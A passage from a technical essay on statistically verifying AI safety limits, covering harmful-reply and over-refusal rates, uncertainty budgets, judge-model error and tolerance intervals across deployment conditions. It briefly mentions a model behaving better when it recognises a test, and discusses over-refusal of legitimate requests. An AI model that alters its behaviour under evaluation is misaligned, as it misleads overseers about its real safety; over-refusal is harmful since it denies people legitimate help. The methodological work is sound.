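Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 show how the two limits work together. Suppose a specification allows harmful replies to at most 1% of harmful requests and refusals of at most 0.5% of legitimate ones. On claude.ai the rates were 0.47% and 0.34%, so the model would meet both limits, ignoring measurement uncertainty. On the bare API it refused no legitimate requests but gave harmful replies to 5.33% of harmful ones, so it would fail. A combined limit of 3% on the average of the two rates would miss this failure, because the average on the API is about 2.7%.

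The developer can justify the second limit in the same way as the first, by counting cases and weighing their severity. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a month and 50,000 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects. A stricter filter that lowers the rate of harmful replies by one percentage point and raises the rate of over-refusal by the same amount would prevent 10 harmful replies a month and block 500 legitimate requests. The filter is worthwhile only if a harmful reply is, on average, more than 50 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. That is easy to believe if the harmful replies help with violent crime, but harder to believe if they are mildly offensive jokes, especially when some of the people refused are asking about an overdose.

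When a new version refuses fewer legitimate requests, a developer may consider whether that justifies a looser limit on harmful replies. Drug regulators differ somewhat on a similar question. FDA says that a wider margin may be justified for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. EMA does not accept a wider margin based on an advantage that the company only expects, and advises testing for the advantage separately. EMA's approach suits AI systems better, because a developer can measure both refusals of legitimate requests and harmful replies before release.

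Both limits should apply in every declared condition. An assistant that understands Hindi poorly might refuse many ordinary questions about credit, and testing for over-refusal only in English would not reveal this.

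## An uncertainty budget for a safety score

Suppose the developer in the Lucknow example allows harmful replies to at most 5% of harmful requests in Hindi chat. It runs 1,000 test requests, and a judge model counts 40 failures. The usual confidence interval around this 4% failure rate covers only sampling error. A different judge, or the same judge with reworded instructions, might have counted 20 or 90 failures in the same replies.

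Laboratories handle different kinds of error with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every known source of error, its size, and how the sources combine. Most follow the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) describes its basic method.

### How a budget works

A laboratory first defines the quantity it wants to measure, in as much detail as the accuracy it needs requires. To measure a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre, it has to specify the temperature, because the bar expands as it warms, but the temperature hardly matters if the nearest millimetre is enough. For a safety score, the definition covers the behaviour, the cases, the condition and the standard for counting a reply as a failure.

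The laboratory then writes the result y as a function of everything that could affect it, y = f(x₁, …, x_N), and gives each input a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. It can do this in two ways:

- **Type A:** it analyses repeated observations statistically. If n independent readings have a standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty of their average is s/√n.
- **Type B:** it uses other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience. If it knows only that an error lies between −a and +a, it treats every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3.

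Suppose the average of several voltmeter readings has a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts, and the manufacturer's specification allows an error of up to 15 microvolts either way. The Type B uncertainty is 15/√3 = 8.7 microvolts. The combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts.

Type A and Type B describe how the laboratory estimated an uncertainty, so they don't correspond to random and systematic error. Type B isn't necessarily the weaker method. A standard deviation calculated from only ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, and a good specification may be more reliable.

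The general formula for combining the inputs is

u²(y) = Σ c_i² u²(x_i) + 2 Σ_{i<j} c_i c_j u(x_i, x_j).

The sensitivity coefficient c_i is the amount by which y changes when x_i changes by one unit. The covariance u(x_i, x_j) is positive if the errors in two inputs tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a shopkeeper weighs a full jar of honey, then the empty jar, on a scale that reads 5 g too high. The error cancels when the shopkeeper subtracts the second reading from the first. In the formula, the two coefficients are +1 and −1, so the positive covariance makes the uncertainty of the difference smaller. Multiplying u(y) by a coverage factor, usually 2, gives the expanded uncertainty.

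The formula treats f as a straight line near the measured values and gives a symmetrical interval. Both can be poor approximations for failure rates close to zero. JCGM's introduction to the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* series (2023) describes a Monte Carlo alternative, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each input and recalculates the result.

### Verdicts instead of readings

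JCGM wrote the guide for quantities, such as lengths and voltages. The method applies to a failure rate, which is also a quantity. But the rate is calculated from verdicts of "failure" or "safe", which are categories and so have no standard deviation.

At the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, proposed extending the guide to categories. A classifier would report a probability for every class instead of one answer, and a single number would then summarise how uncertain it is. One candidate is the normalised entropy,

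H = −Σ p_k log_K p_k,

where p_k is the probability of class k and K is the number of classes. It is 0 when one class is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. A judge that gives a reply a 90% chance of being safe has an entropy of 0.47, and one that gives it 99% has an entropy of 0.08.

Bilson and colleagues trace a classifier's uncertainty to five sources: errors in its training data, inputs that are ambiguous between classes, the choice of model, the model's fitted parameters, and errors in the new data it classifies. I expect ambiguous inputs to matter a great deal for a judge model.

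An explanation of how to open a lock is harmless when given to a locksmith but useful to a burglar, and the reply alone may not show which of them asked.

If a judge's probabilities are accurate, a developer can add them up to estimate the number of failures. Ten replies that each have a 10% chance of being harmful add up to one expected failure, but if the judge had only labelled each of them "safe", the count would be zero. The developer would first have to check against human verdicts that about one in ten such replies is harmful. In 2025, metrologists had not agreed on how to express uncertainty about categories, or even on whether assigning a category counts as measurement.

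### Sampled items and repeated runs

The amount of uncertainty that comes from the test items depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. A limit on the true failure rate concerns generalised accuracy, because customers' requests will differ from those in the test.

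The distinction changes the standard error. Suppose a developer runs each of N requests R times. Let σ_B² be the variance between requests, which arises because some are harder than others, and σ_W² the average variance within a request, which arises because a model may answer it safely once and harmfully the next time. The variance of the measured rate is then

σ_W²/(NR) for the fixed set, and σ_B²/N + σ_W²/(NR) for all similar requests.

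Repeated runs reduce only the part of the uncertainty that depends on R, the number of runs per request. For example, a test of 300 requests might find a failure rate of 5%. If the same 15 requests fail every time and the rest never do, the standard error of the estimated failure rate on similar requests is 1.3 percentage points, however often the developer repeats the test. If every request instead has a 5% chance of failing on each run, running each one ten times reduces the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.4.

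Real tests fall in between, and two tests with the same average can differ in where they fall. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two sets of reasoning tasks, logic problems and word problems about tables, on which a group of models scored about 83%. Compared with the logic problems, the models' results on the word problems were more consistent when they repeated a question but varied more from one question to another. Keller and colleagues estimate both kinds of variation with a statistical model that can give narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions.

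Each repeat also has to be a new run of the model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent the same material to judge models several times, but the software relaying the requests initially returned a stored copy of the first answer in 99.8% of cases. This would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether careful versions of the same grading instructions give nearly the same rate. It used 12 versions that shared one definition of harm. They differed in whether they asked the judge to check each claim in a reply separately or assess the reply overall, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. The same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied all 12 versions to the same replies,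 which six models had given to 400 harmful requests.

The measured rate of harmful replies for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording alone, with the structure and the description of the judge unchanged, changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1, the rates from all 12 versions were within 2.1 points of one another.

Most of the change came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the test. The rate for these requests changed by 39.6 points, while no other category's rate changed by more than 5.4. The instructions may therefore matter much less for a test about weapons or fraud, although an error of even four points would use up most margins. Zhang had no human verdicts, so the experiment shows that the versions disagree but not which is right.

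### Swapping whole scorers

Wording is only one part of a scoring method. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, split five safety benchmarks into prompt sets and scorers. A scorer includes the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold for "unsafe". They then used every scorer to grade the replies of 13 open models to every prompt set. Because all five scorers graded the same stored replies, differences between their scores could not come from the models under test.

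Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points between scorers and 9.9 between prompt sets. But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer was almost useless for comparing models because it treats nearly any answer as a failure. It rated 97% of the replies to the benchmark's prompts as unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same replies as unsafe.

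This is partly a disagreement about what "unsafe" means, and JCGM lists an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured as a source of uncertainty. A developer can remove that part by adopting one rule, for example that a reply fails only if it contains details someone could act on. The judge's error in applying the rule remains and belongs in the budget.

### Why more items cannot remove judge error

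*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) groups these sources under the name "total evaluation error". The method comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the pupil. Each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect for the item, one for the wording of the prompt, one for the judge, and interactions between them. For example, an item and a judge interact if one judge is unusually strict about medical questions.

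Leaving out the terms for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, the variance of the average score is

σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_judge/M + σ²_item×wording/(NV) + σ²_item×judge/(NM) + σ²_wording×judge/(VM) + σ²_other/(NVM) + σ²_repeat/(NVMR),

for N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats. Each variance shrinks only with the numbers beneath it. The third term has no N, so a larger test leaves it unchanged.

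Suppose the failure rate is about 5% and judges' scores differ with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 300 items and one judge, the sampling error is 1.26 points and the total error is √(1.26² + 2²) = 2.4 points. Increasing the number of items to 30,000 only reduces the total to 2.0 points. Having four judges each score the original 300 items reduces it to 1.6 points, and takes 1,200 verdicts instead of 30,000. This calculation ignores interactions between judges and items.

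Messing applied the formula to 141 request-reply pairs from the AILuminate safety benchmark, graded by three judge models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, the interaction between judge and item for 16.7%, and the interaction between judge and wording for 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. About 94% of the replies were safe, and the disagreement was concentrated in the few borderline cases. Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges vary, but the share of variance involving judges stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

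In this application and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so a published margin of ±1 point should have been roughly ±2 to ±3. Extra data can even make an interval more misleading, because the interval can narrow around the wrong value. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons.

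Using three wordings and three judges on the 141 items would roughly halve the standard error and require only nine times as many judgements as a single pass. Going on to five wordings and eight repeats would require 120 times as many and reduce the standard error by just another 5%.

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Anand found that open judge models disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after allowing for differences in how they used the scale, so three judges from one family are less useful than three from different families. Changing the question can also help more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, instead of for a score from 0 to 5, their disagreement about particular systems almost disappeared. These were tests of general answer quality, so the gain might be smaller for safety.

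Messing's formula treats the scaffold as another source of error, which suits a claim about a model in general. For a specification, the formula should change only by treating the scaffold as a declared condition, because averaging over scaffolds would hide the degradation that the limit is meant to control.

### Correcting a biased judge

A panel of judges doesn't help with an error they all share, such as overlooking harmful advice in romanised Hindi. To find it, the developer needs a sample of replies that people have graded carefully. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will on average report

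m = s·p + f·(1 − p), and therefore p = (m − f)/(s − f).

Suppose the judge in Lucknow catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. The measured 4.0% then corresponds to a true failure rate of (4.0 − 1)/(90 − 1) = 3.4%. When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can inflate the measured rate noticeably, because nearly all the replies are safe. Here, false alarms make up about a quarter of the 40 recorded failures.

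The correction is also uncertain. If people have graded 500 safe replies and 100 harmful ones, the standard uncertainty is 0.45 percentage points for the 1% false-alarm rate and 3 points for the 90% detection rate. The sensitivity coefficients are about −1.09 and −0.04, so the two rates contribute 0.48 and 0.11 points to the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Grading more safe replies would therefore reduce that uncertainty far more than grading more harmful ones.

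Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend repeating this kind of check as models change, because a judge validated on blunt refusals may misjudge long replies that refuse and then explain.

### The budget for Hindi chat

With these pieces, the developer can draw up a budget for the corrected rate of 3.4%. The figures are invented.

| Source | How the developer evaluates it | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) |
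|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled requests | Binomial formula for 1,000 requests | A | 0.70 |
| Repeated runs | Already in the row above | – | – |
| Wording of the requests | Pilot with several rewordings | A | 0.56 |
| Choice of judge | Covered by the next row | – | – |
| Correction for judge bias | Human verdicts on 600 replies | A | 0.50 |
| Scoring format | Bounds on 10 unreadable verdicts | B | 0.32 |
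| **Combined** | Square root of the sum of squares | | **1.07** |

Two rows are empty because JCGM warns against counting the same error twice. Each request ran once, so the variation between runs is already part of the scatter in the sample. The developer has also corrected this judge's rate against human verdicts, so it no longer matters that another judge would have reported a different raw rate. A developer without human verdicts would have to enter the spread between judges, and would still not know about the errors the judges share.

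The entry for scoring format shows how Type B evaluation works. Suppose the judge marked 35 replies as failures and gave 10 verdicts that the software could not read. The measured rate could be from 3.5% to 4.5%, so the developer uses the midpoint, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5/√3 = 0.29 points, which becomes 0.32 after the correction for bias. Such technical problems can have much larger effects. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, one of five prompt wordings didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Counting them as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. A switch from open to multiple-choice questions doesn't belong in this row, because it changes the quantity being measured.

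With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 3.4% ± 2.1 points. The sample alone would have given 4.0% ± 1.2 points. Ten times as many requests would lower the combined standard uncertainty only from 1.07 to 0.85 points, so the developer should probably test more wordings and have people grade more safe replies next. Whether 3.4% ± 2.1 points passes a 5% limit depends on the decision rule, including any guard band.

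The sum of squares assumes the errors are independent. If unreadable and wrong verdicts both occur mainly for long replies, the developer has to add a covariance term.

### Which errors cancel in a comparison

When a developer tests two conditions with the same requests, errors common to both measurements can cancel out of the difference. Suppose 15 of 300 requests fail in English and 24 of their translations fail in Hindi, a degradation of 3 percentage points. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points. With the same requests in both languages, and 12 of them failing in both, the standard error is 1.3 points, because a request that fails in both doesn't affect the difference.

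Using the same judges helps in the same way. Anand gives a formula for comparing two systems, which also works for two conditions. The variance of the difference is

2 · [σ²_ci/N + σ²_cj/M + σ²_cij/(NM) + σ²_e/(NMR)],

where c stands for condition, i for item, j for judge and e for what is left over. The general difficulty of the items and the general strictness of the judges have dropped out. But the second term remains, and it again has no N. It describes judges who are stricter in one condition than in the other.

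Zhang's results show that the cancelling can be far from complete. Across the 12 sets of instructions, the measured rate varied by 13.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 17.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference between the two models ranged from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so about half the variation cancelled. The difference between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 ranged from 10 to 32 points, so almost none of the variation cancelled. One model's replies under two conditions may be more similar than the replies of two different models, but a developer has to check that.

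Under the formula for a biased judge, the measured degradation is (s − f) times the true degradation if s and f are the same in both conditions. The false alarms cancel, but the missed failures still shrink the measured difference. With the Lucknow judge, a true degradation of 3 points would appear as 2.7.

If the judge is worse in one condition, the error can be much larger. Suppose it catches 90% of failures in English but only 70% in Hindi, with 1% false alarms in both. True failure rates of 5% in English and 8% in Hindi would then appear as 5.5% and 6.5%, so the measurement would miss about two thirds of the degradation. Extra false alarms in Hindi would instead create apparent degradation that isn't there. The developer therefore needs human verdicts from both conditions, especially when the language or the length of the replies changes.

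Judges' bias toward the answer they see first may vary between systems. When Anand's judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often if its answer came first. This advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and a maximum of 25, so presenting the answers in the same order every time would not have made the comparison fair. Judges should see each pair in both orders.

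### Errors that no budget contains

A budget can include only the errors someone has thought of. JCGM points out that a systematic effect nobody has recognised still contributes to the error, and that measures of uncertainty aren't meant to cover blunders such as running the wrong configuration. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the measured failure rate may be too low across all items, runs and judges, and the budget would then show a small uncertainty around a wrong figure.

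A budget also can't establish that the test measures the right behaviour. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech and would therefore produce precise but incomplete estimates. Human verdicts don't solve this problem, because they only show how well the judge agrees with the people who graded the replies.

Comparing different tests of the same behaviour can give some warning. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether benchmarks that claim to cover the same kind of harm rank models similarly. For fraud, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. For privacy it was 0.29, well below the 0.69 between privacy and other kinds of harm within the same benchmark. A developer could measure a "privacy failure rate" very precisely with one of these benchmarks, while another ranked the same models quite differently.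 The developer would have to decide which privacy failures it wants to limit before drawing up a budget for such a rate.

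## Tolerance intervals: covering most conditions instead of the average

The uncertainty budget for Hindi chat describes a single condition. A specification may cover hundreds, and a developer can test only some of them. Each customer runs the assistant in one particular condition and wants to know whether it is likely to meet the limit there, which the average failure rate across the tested conditions doesn't show. Statisticians address this kind of question with a tolerance interval.

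### Two meanings of the term

JCGM's 2012 guide to conformity assessment defines a tolerance interval as the "interval of permissible values of a property", and notes that the term means something different in statistics. "Permitted range" is a clearer name for the guide's interval, which someone chooses before measuring anything. For example, if the limit on harmful replies is 5%, the interval runs from 0% to 5%.

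A statistical tolerance interval is a range calculated from measurements that contains at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. For example, it might cover at least 95% of the declared conditions with 95% confidence, which engineers abbreviate to "95/95". A system meets the requirement if this interval lies inside the permitted range. If a data sheet gives only "tolerance interval: 0% to 5%", readers can't tell whether that is the permitted range or the measured result.

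### Three bounds from ten conditions

Suppose the developer draws ten conditions at random from its declared set and runs 1,000 harmful requests in each. The failure rates (invented) are 1.2%, 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.3%, 2.6%, 2.9%, 3.1%, 3.4%, 3.9% and 4.8%. Their mean m is 2.8% and their standard deviation s is 1.06 percentage points. Assume for now that failure rates across conditions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Only high rates are a problem, so each interval needs just an upper bound:

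| What the bound covers | Formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all conditions | m + t · s/√n | 3.4% |
| The next condition drawn | m + t · s · √(1 + 1/n) | 4.8% |
| At least 95% of all conditions | m + k · s | 5.9% |

Here n is 10, t is 1.83 (from Student's t distribution) and k is 2.91, the tolerance factor for ten conditions. All three bounds use 95% confidence. With a limit of 5%, the developer can claim that the average meets the limit and that the next condition probably will too. But it can't make the 95/95 claim, even though all ten conditions passed.

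The bound for the average is the least useful to a customer because it approaches 2.8% as the developer tests more conditions, however bad the worst conditions are. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns that people sometimes read an interval for the average as a measure of how much results vary, when it only describes how precisely the average is known.

If many developers each drew ten conditions and calculated the bound for the next condition, their bounds would cover 95% of conditions on average, but about a third of the developers would get a bound that covered less than 95%. If they calculated the tolerance bound instead, only 5% of them would get a bound that covered less than 95%.

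### Wilks's rule

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a method that works for a distribution of any shape. In its simplest form, the developer only has to count passes. Suppose that fewer than a share p of all conditions would pass. The chance that n randomly drawn conditions all pass is then below pⁿ. If they do all pass, the developer can therefore claim that at least a share p would pass, with confidence

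1 − pⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of conditions would pass, the developer needs 59 passing conditions, which give a confidence of 95.2%; 58 give 94.9%. Three passing conditions give only 1 − 0.95³ = 14% confidence in that claim. At 95% confidence, three passes support the claim that at least 37% of conditions would pass, and the ten conditions above support a share of 74%.

| Share of conditions that pass | Conditions needed, all passing, for 95% confidence |
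|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

The developer can use the rule without setting a limit, because the highest of 59 failure rates is itself a 95/95 upper bound. Nuclear engineers use the rule this way when they run a reactor simulation many times with randomly varied inputs and take the worst result. The German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the formula to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017).

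If the developer wants to allow one failing condition, it must test 93 conditions instead of 59, and it must decide this before testing starts. A developer that plans for 59, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 has two chances to pass. If exactly 95% of conditions meet the limit, its chance of passing is 7.5% instead of the intended 5%.

The method is often stricter than it needs to be, which *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes as a major limitation. With 92 conditions, for example, the second-highest rate gives slightly less than 95% confidence, so the developer has to use the highest, which gives 99.1% confidence and probably a higher bound than necessary.

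Pál and Makai object in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that a second set of runs may well give a higher bound than the first. The chance of this is one half if both sets are the same size and there are no ties. This doesn't refute the method, since the 95% is how often the procedure works, but a developer must not run the test twice and report the lower bound. They also point out that the formula changes when more than one output has a limit. A developer that limits both harmful replies and over-refusal can still use 59 conditions if it counts a condition as passing only when both limits are met.

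### The normal version and its weakness near zero

Few developers will test 59 conditions. A smaller number can be enough if they assume a normal distribution and use the bound m + k · s. The factor k depends on the number of conditions:

k = t(n − 1, 0.95, δ)/√n, with δ = 1.645 · √n,

where t is the 95% point of a non-central t distribution. For 95/95, k is 7.66 with three conditions, 2.91 with ten and 2.22 with thirty. It approaches 1.645, which would be the right factor if the developer knew the mean and standard deviation exactly.

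Three conditions are too few for a tight bound, as Gringras's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. The model's degradation was 2.0 percentage points under ReAct, 1.3 under the critic and 15.5 under map-reduce. The mean is 6.3 points and the standard deviation 8.0, so the upper bound for 95% of scaffolds is 6.3 + 7.66 × 8.0, or about 68 points. Even this loose bound assumes that scaffolds were drawn at random from a population in which degradation is normally distributed, and Gringras's scaffolds weren't chosen that way.

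The normal assumption fits worst when failure rates are near zero, because they can't fall much but can rise a great deal. Blatman and colleagues warn that the normal method can give bounds that are too low on such lopsided data. Suppose an assistant fails in about 0.5% of cases under 90% of conditions and in 12% of cases under the rest. A random sample of ten conditions has a 35% chance of including none of the bad ones. If the ten measured rates then had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the normal bound would be 0.8%. Wilks's rule would at least limit the claim to 74% of conditions.

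A common remedy is to replace each rate p with its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no lower limit, and then convert the bound back to a rate. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review, does this because most of its proportions are below 20% or above 80%. For the ten invented conditions, this method raises the 95/95 bound from 5.9% to 8.3%. Ten conditions are too few to show which distribution shape is right, so the developer should choose one before the test and explain why.

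### Noise and real differences

Measured failure rates vary more than true ones because sampling error adds to the real differences between conditions. With 1,000 requests per condition and a failure rate of 2.8%, the sampling variance is 2.8 × 97.2/1,000 = 0.27 squared percentage points. The variance of the ten measured rates is 1.13, which leaves 0.86 for real differences. This lowers the standard deviation from 1.06 points to 0.93. If the developer had run 200 requests per condition and seen the same spread, the sampling variance would have been 1.36, which is more than the measured 1.13, so the ten conditions could all have had the same true rate.

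A random-effects model makes this separation explicit:

measured rate in condition j = μ + b_j + e_j,

where μ is the average over all conditions, b_j is the real departure of condition j from it, and e_j is the measurement error. The standard deviation of b_j is called τ. Medical researchers use the model to combine clinical trials, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual interval for the true effect in a new trial. Its one-sided version, applied to the next condition, is

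μ̂ + t · √(τ̂² + SE²) = 2.8 + 1.86 × √(0.86 + 0.11) = 4.6%,

where SE is the standard error of the average. The earlier figure of 4.8% was a bound for the next *measured* rate.

To get a 95/95 bound, the developer also has to allow for uncertainty in τ. One way is to resample the tested conditions, then the requests within each, with replacement, and recalculate the bound for 95% of conditions. After repeating this several thousand times, the developer takes the value that 95% of the results lie below. This method is rough with only ten conditions. A simpler choice is to keep the 5.9% calculated from the measured rates, which errs on the high side if the distribution is normal.

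When a condition has no observed failures, the usual formula gives it a sampling variance of zero, as if the developer knew that the true rate was exactly zero. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) avoids this by using Wilson score intervals, whose upper end for no failures in n cases is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 1.3% for 300 cases. Modelling the failure counts directly also avoids the problem.

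The model can't remove judge error that differs between conditions. If the judge is stricter in Hindi than in English, the difference becomes part of τ. To calculate degradation, the developer subtracts the same reference rate from every condition's rate, so an error in the reference rate shifts all the results by the same amount and doesn't affect their spread. The developer therefore has to account for the reference rate's uncertainty separately in the bound.

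Measured rates are noisy, so applying Wilks's rule to them supports only the claim that 95% of conditions would pass the same test, and a small test will sometimes pass a condition that is over the limit. Requiring strong evidence in every condition would fail good systems, as it does with many small groups. If a system has an 80% chance of being certified in each condition, its chance of being certified in all 59 is about two in a million.

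### A precedent from chemical laboratories

Pharmaceutical laboratories already use tolerance intervals to decide whether an assay, a method of chemical analysis, is good enough. Hubert, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues (2007) describe the procedure in *Harmonization of strategies for the validation of quantitative analytical procedures*. The laboratory repeatedly measures samples of several known concentrations. For each concentration, it calculates an interval that should contain a chosen share of future errors. It then plots the intervals against concentration to produce an accuracy profile. The assay is valid at concentrations where the interval stays within the acceptance limits.

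*Risk management for analytical methods based on the total error concept*, by Boulanger, Dewé and colleagues, gives an example with 12 measurements at each of four concentrations. At least 80% of results had to be within 15% of the true value. At a true concentration of 48.2, the assay read 2.7 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The interval for future errors ran from −6.5 to +1.2, within the limits of ±7.2, so the assay passed at this concentration. It also passed at the other three.

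This interval is the weaker kind, which covers 80% of future results only on average. A current example, *Prospective ICH Q2(R2)-Aligned Total-Error Validation of Label-Free Untargeted Proteomics*, calculates both an average-coverage interval and a 95/95 interval, the latter from 4,000 rounds of resampling, but requires only the average-coverage interval to lie inside the ±30% limits. An AI developer that adopts the method should state which interval must lie inside its limits.

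Boulanger and colleagues also found that the rule can reject a good assay. In one simulation, 85% of results were within the limits, more than the required 80%, yet the chance of passing fell towards zero as the sample grew. This happened because the interval leaves out 10% of results at each end, while the assay was biased and nearly all its large errors were at the same end. A one-sided bound on a failure rate doesn't have this defect.

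Laboratories also use a version of the random-effects model, because measurements from the same run (one session on the instrument) resemble one another. *Application of accuracy profile-based evaluation in the development of quantitative methods* gives the statistician Mee's formula for the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. If the variance between runs is four times the variance within them, twelve measurements from three runs have 2.75 degrees of freedom, compared with 11 for twelve unrelated measurements. Similarly, thousands of prompts in three languages provide little information about how much languages differ.

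A pooled tolerance interval can hide a problem with an obvious source. In *Method validation of circulating tumour cell enumeration at low cell counts*, the combined tolerance intervals for a team of analysts rarely exceeded the 30% benchmark, but the individual analysts' plots differed strikingly. A developer should likewise plot its results by language and by tool set before pooling them.

### Conformal prediction

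Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a closely related machine-learning method based on ranks. Suppose the developer has tested 19 randomly drawn conditions and draws another. If the order of the draws carries no information (a property called exchangeability), the new condition is equally likely to take any place when all 20 are ranked by failure rate. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst, so the highest failure rate among the first 19 is a 95% upper bound for the next condition.

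This takes 19 conditions where Wilks's rule takes 59, because its guarantee is weaker. The bound from 19 conditions has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of covering fewer than 95% of all conditions. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that a widely used form of conformal prediction can guarantee coverage either on average or with a stated confidence, and that it amounts to applying Wilks's method to a score for each case.

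For an AI system, the score could be a judge's rating of how harmful each session was. Sessions in a new language are not exchangeable with sessions in the tested ones, so the developer has to count languages rather than sessions. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each of K tested groups a weight of 1/(K + 1). The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely bad score that stands in for the new group. With fewer than 19 groups, this last weight is more than 5%, so there is no finite 95% bound. For example, a developer who tested ten thousand sessions in three languages would have no finite 95% bound for a fourth.

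Mallick and colleagues extend the method to use a few early observations from the new group, such as a new customer's first sessions. They assume that a group's size is unrelated to its behaviour. This may well be false for languages, because developers tend to have the most data in the languages where their models are safest.

If the mix of cases changes after the test, the developer can use a weighted form of conformal prediction. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each old case in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. They tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for intervals that contain 90% of new values. Ordinary conformal intervals contained 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%.

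The weights make the sample effectively smaller. A common estimate of its effective size is

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

Suppose 10 of 100 test cases use e-mail, but half of real cases will. Each e-mail case has a weight of 5 and each other case a weight of 0.56, so the effective sample size is 36. Like any reweighting of old results, the method also assumes that the developer knows the new mix of cases and that the system responds to each kind of case as before.

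### When someone picked the conditions by hand

Wilks's rule and the normal factors assume that the developer drew its conditions at random from the declared set. Test designers rarely sample at random even when choosing individual questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling, including 7.0% that used it exclusively. Another 12.3% used only data that was readily available. Developers probably choose languages and scaffolds at random even less often, since they test the ones they know and have graders for.

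This can make the calculation worthless. Suppose 20% of the declared conditions exceed the limit, all of them in languages the developer's staff don't speak. A random sample of 59 would almost certainly include some of these. A list the staff put together might include none, and the developer would then claim 95% coverage when the true figure is 80%. Testing more conditions from the same list would raise the stated confidence without correcting the error.

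Once the declared conditions are written down as a list or as ranges, the developer can use a random number generator to pick conditions and then test every one picked, including those that are awkward to set up. The developer also has to decide what "95% of conditions" means. If every combination is equally likely to be picked, the 95% refers to combinations, and the other 5% could include the one most customers use. The 95% refers to traffic if the chances of selection follow the declared mixture. The bound doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5% can be under either definition, so groups that need protection should have limits of their own.

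A developer that hand-picks its test conditions can still make useful claims. It can report that each of its ten conditions met the limit and restrict the specification to those ten. It can also pick the conditions it expects to be hardest and argue that the rest are easier. That argument may be sound, but it rests on judgement and has no confidence level. Testing a few randomly drawn conditions is a good check, because a worse result on any of them than on all the hand-picked ones would show that the developer's judgement was wrong.

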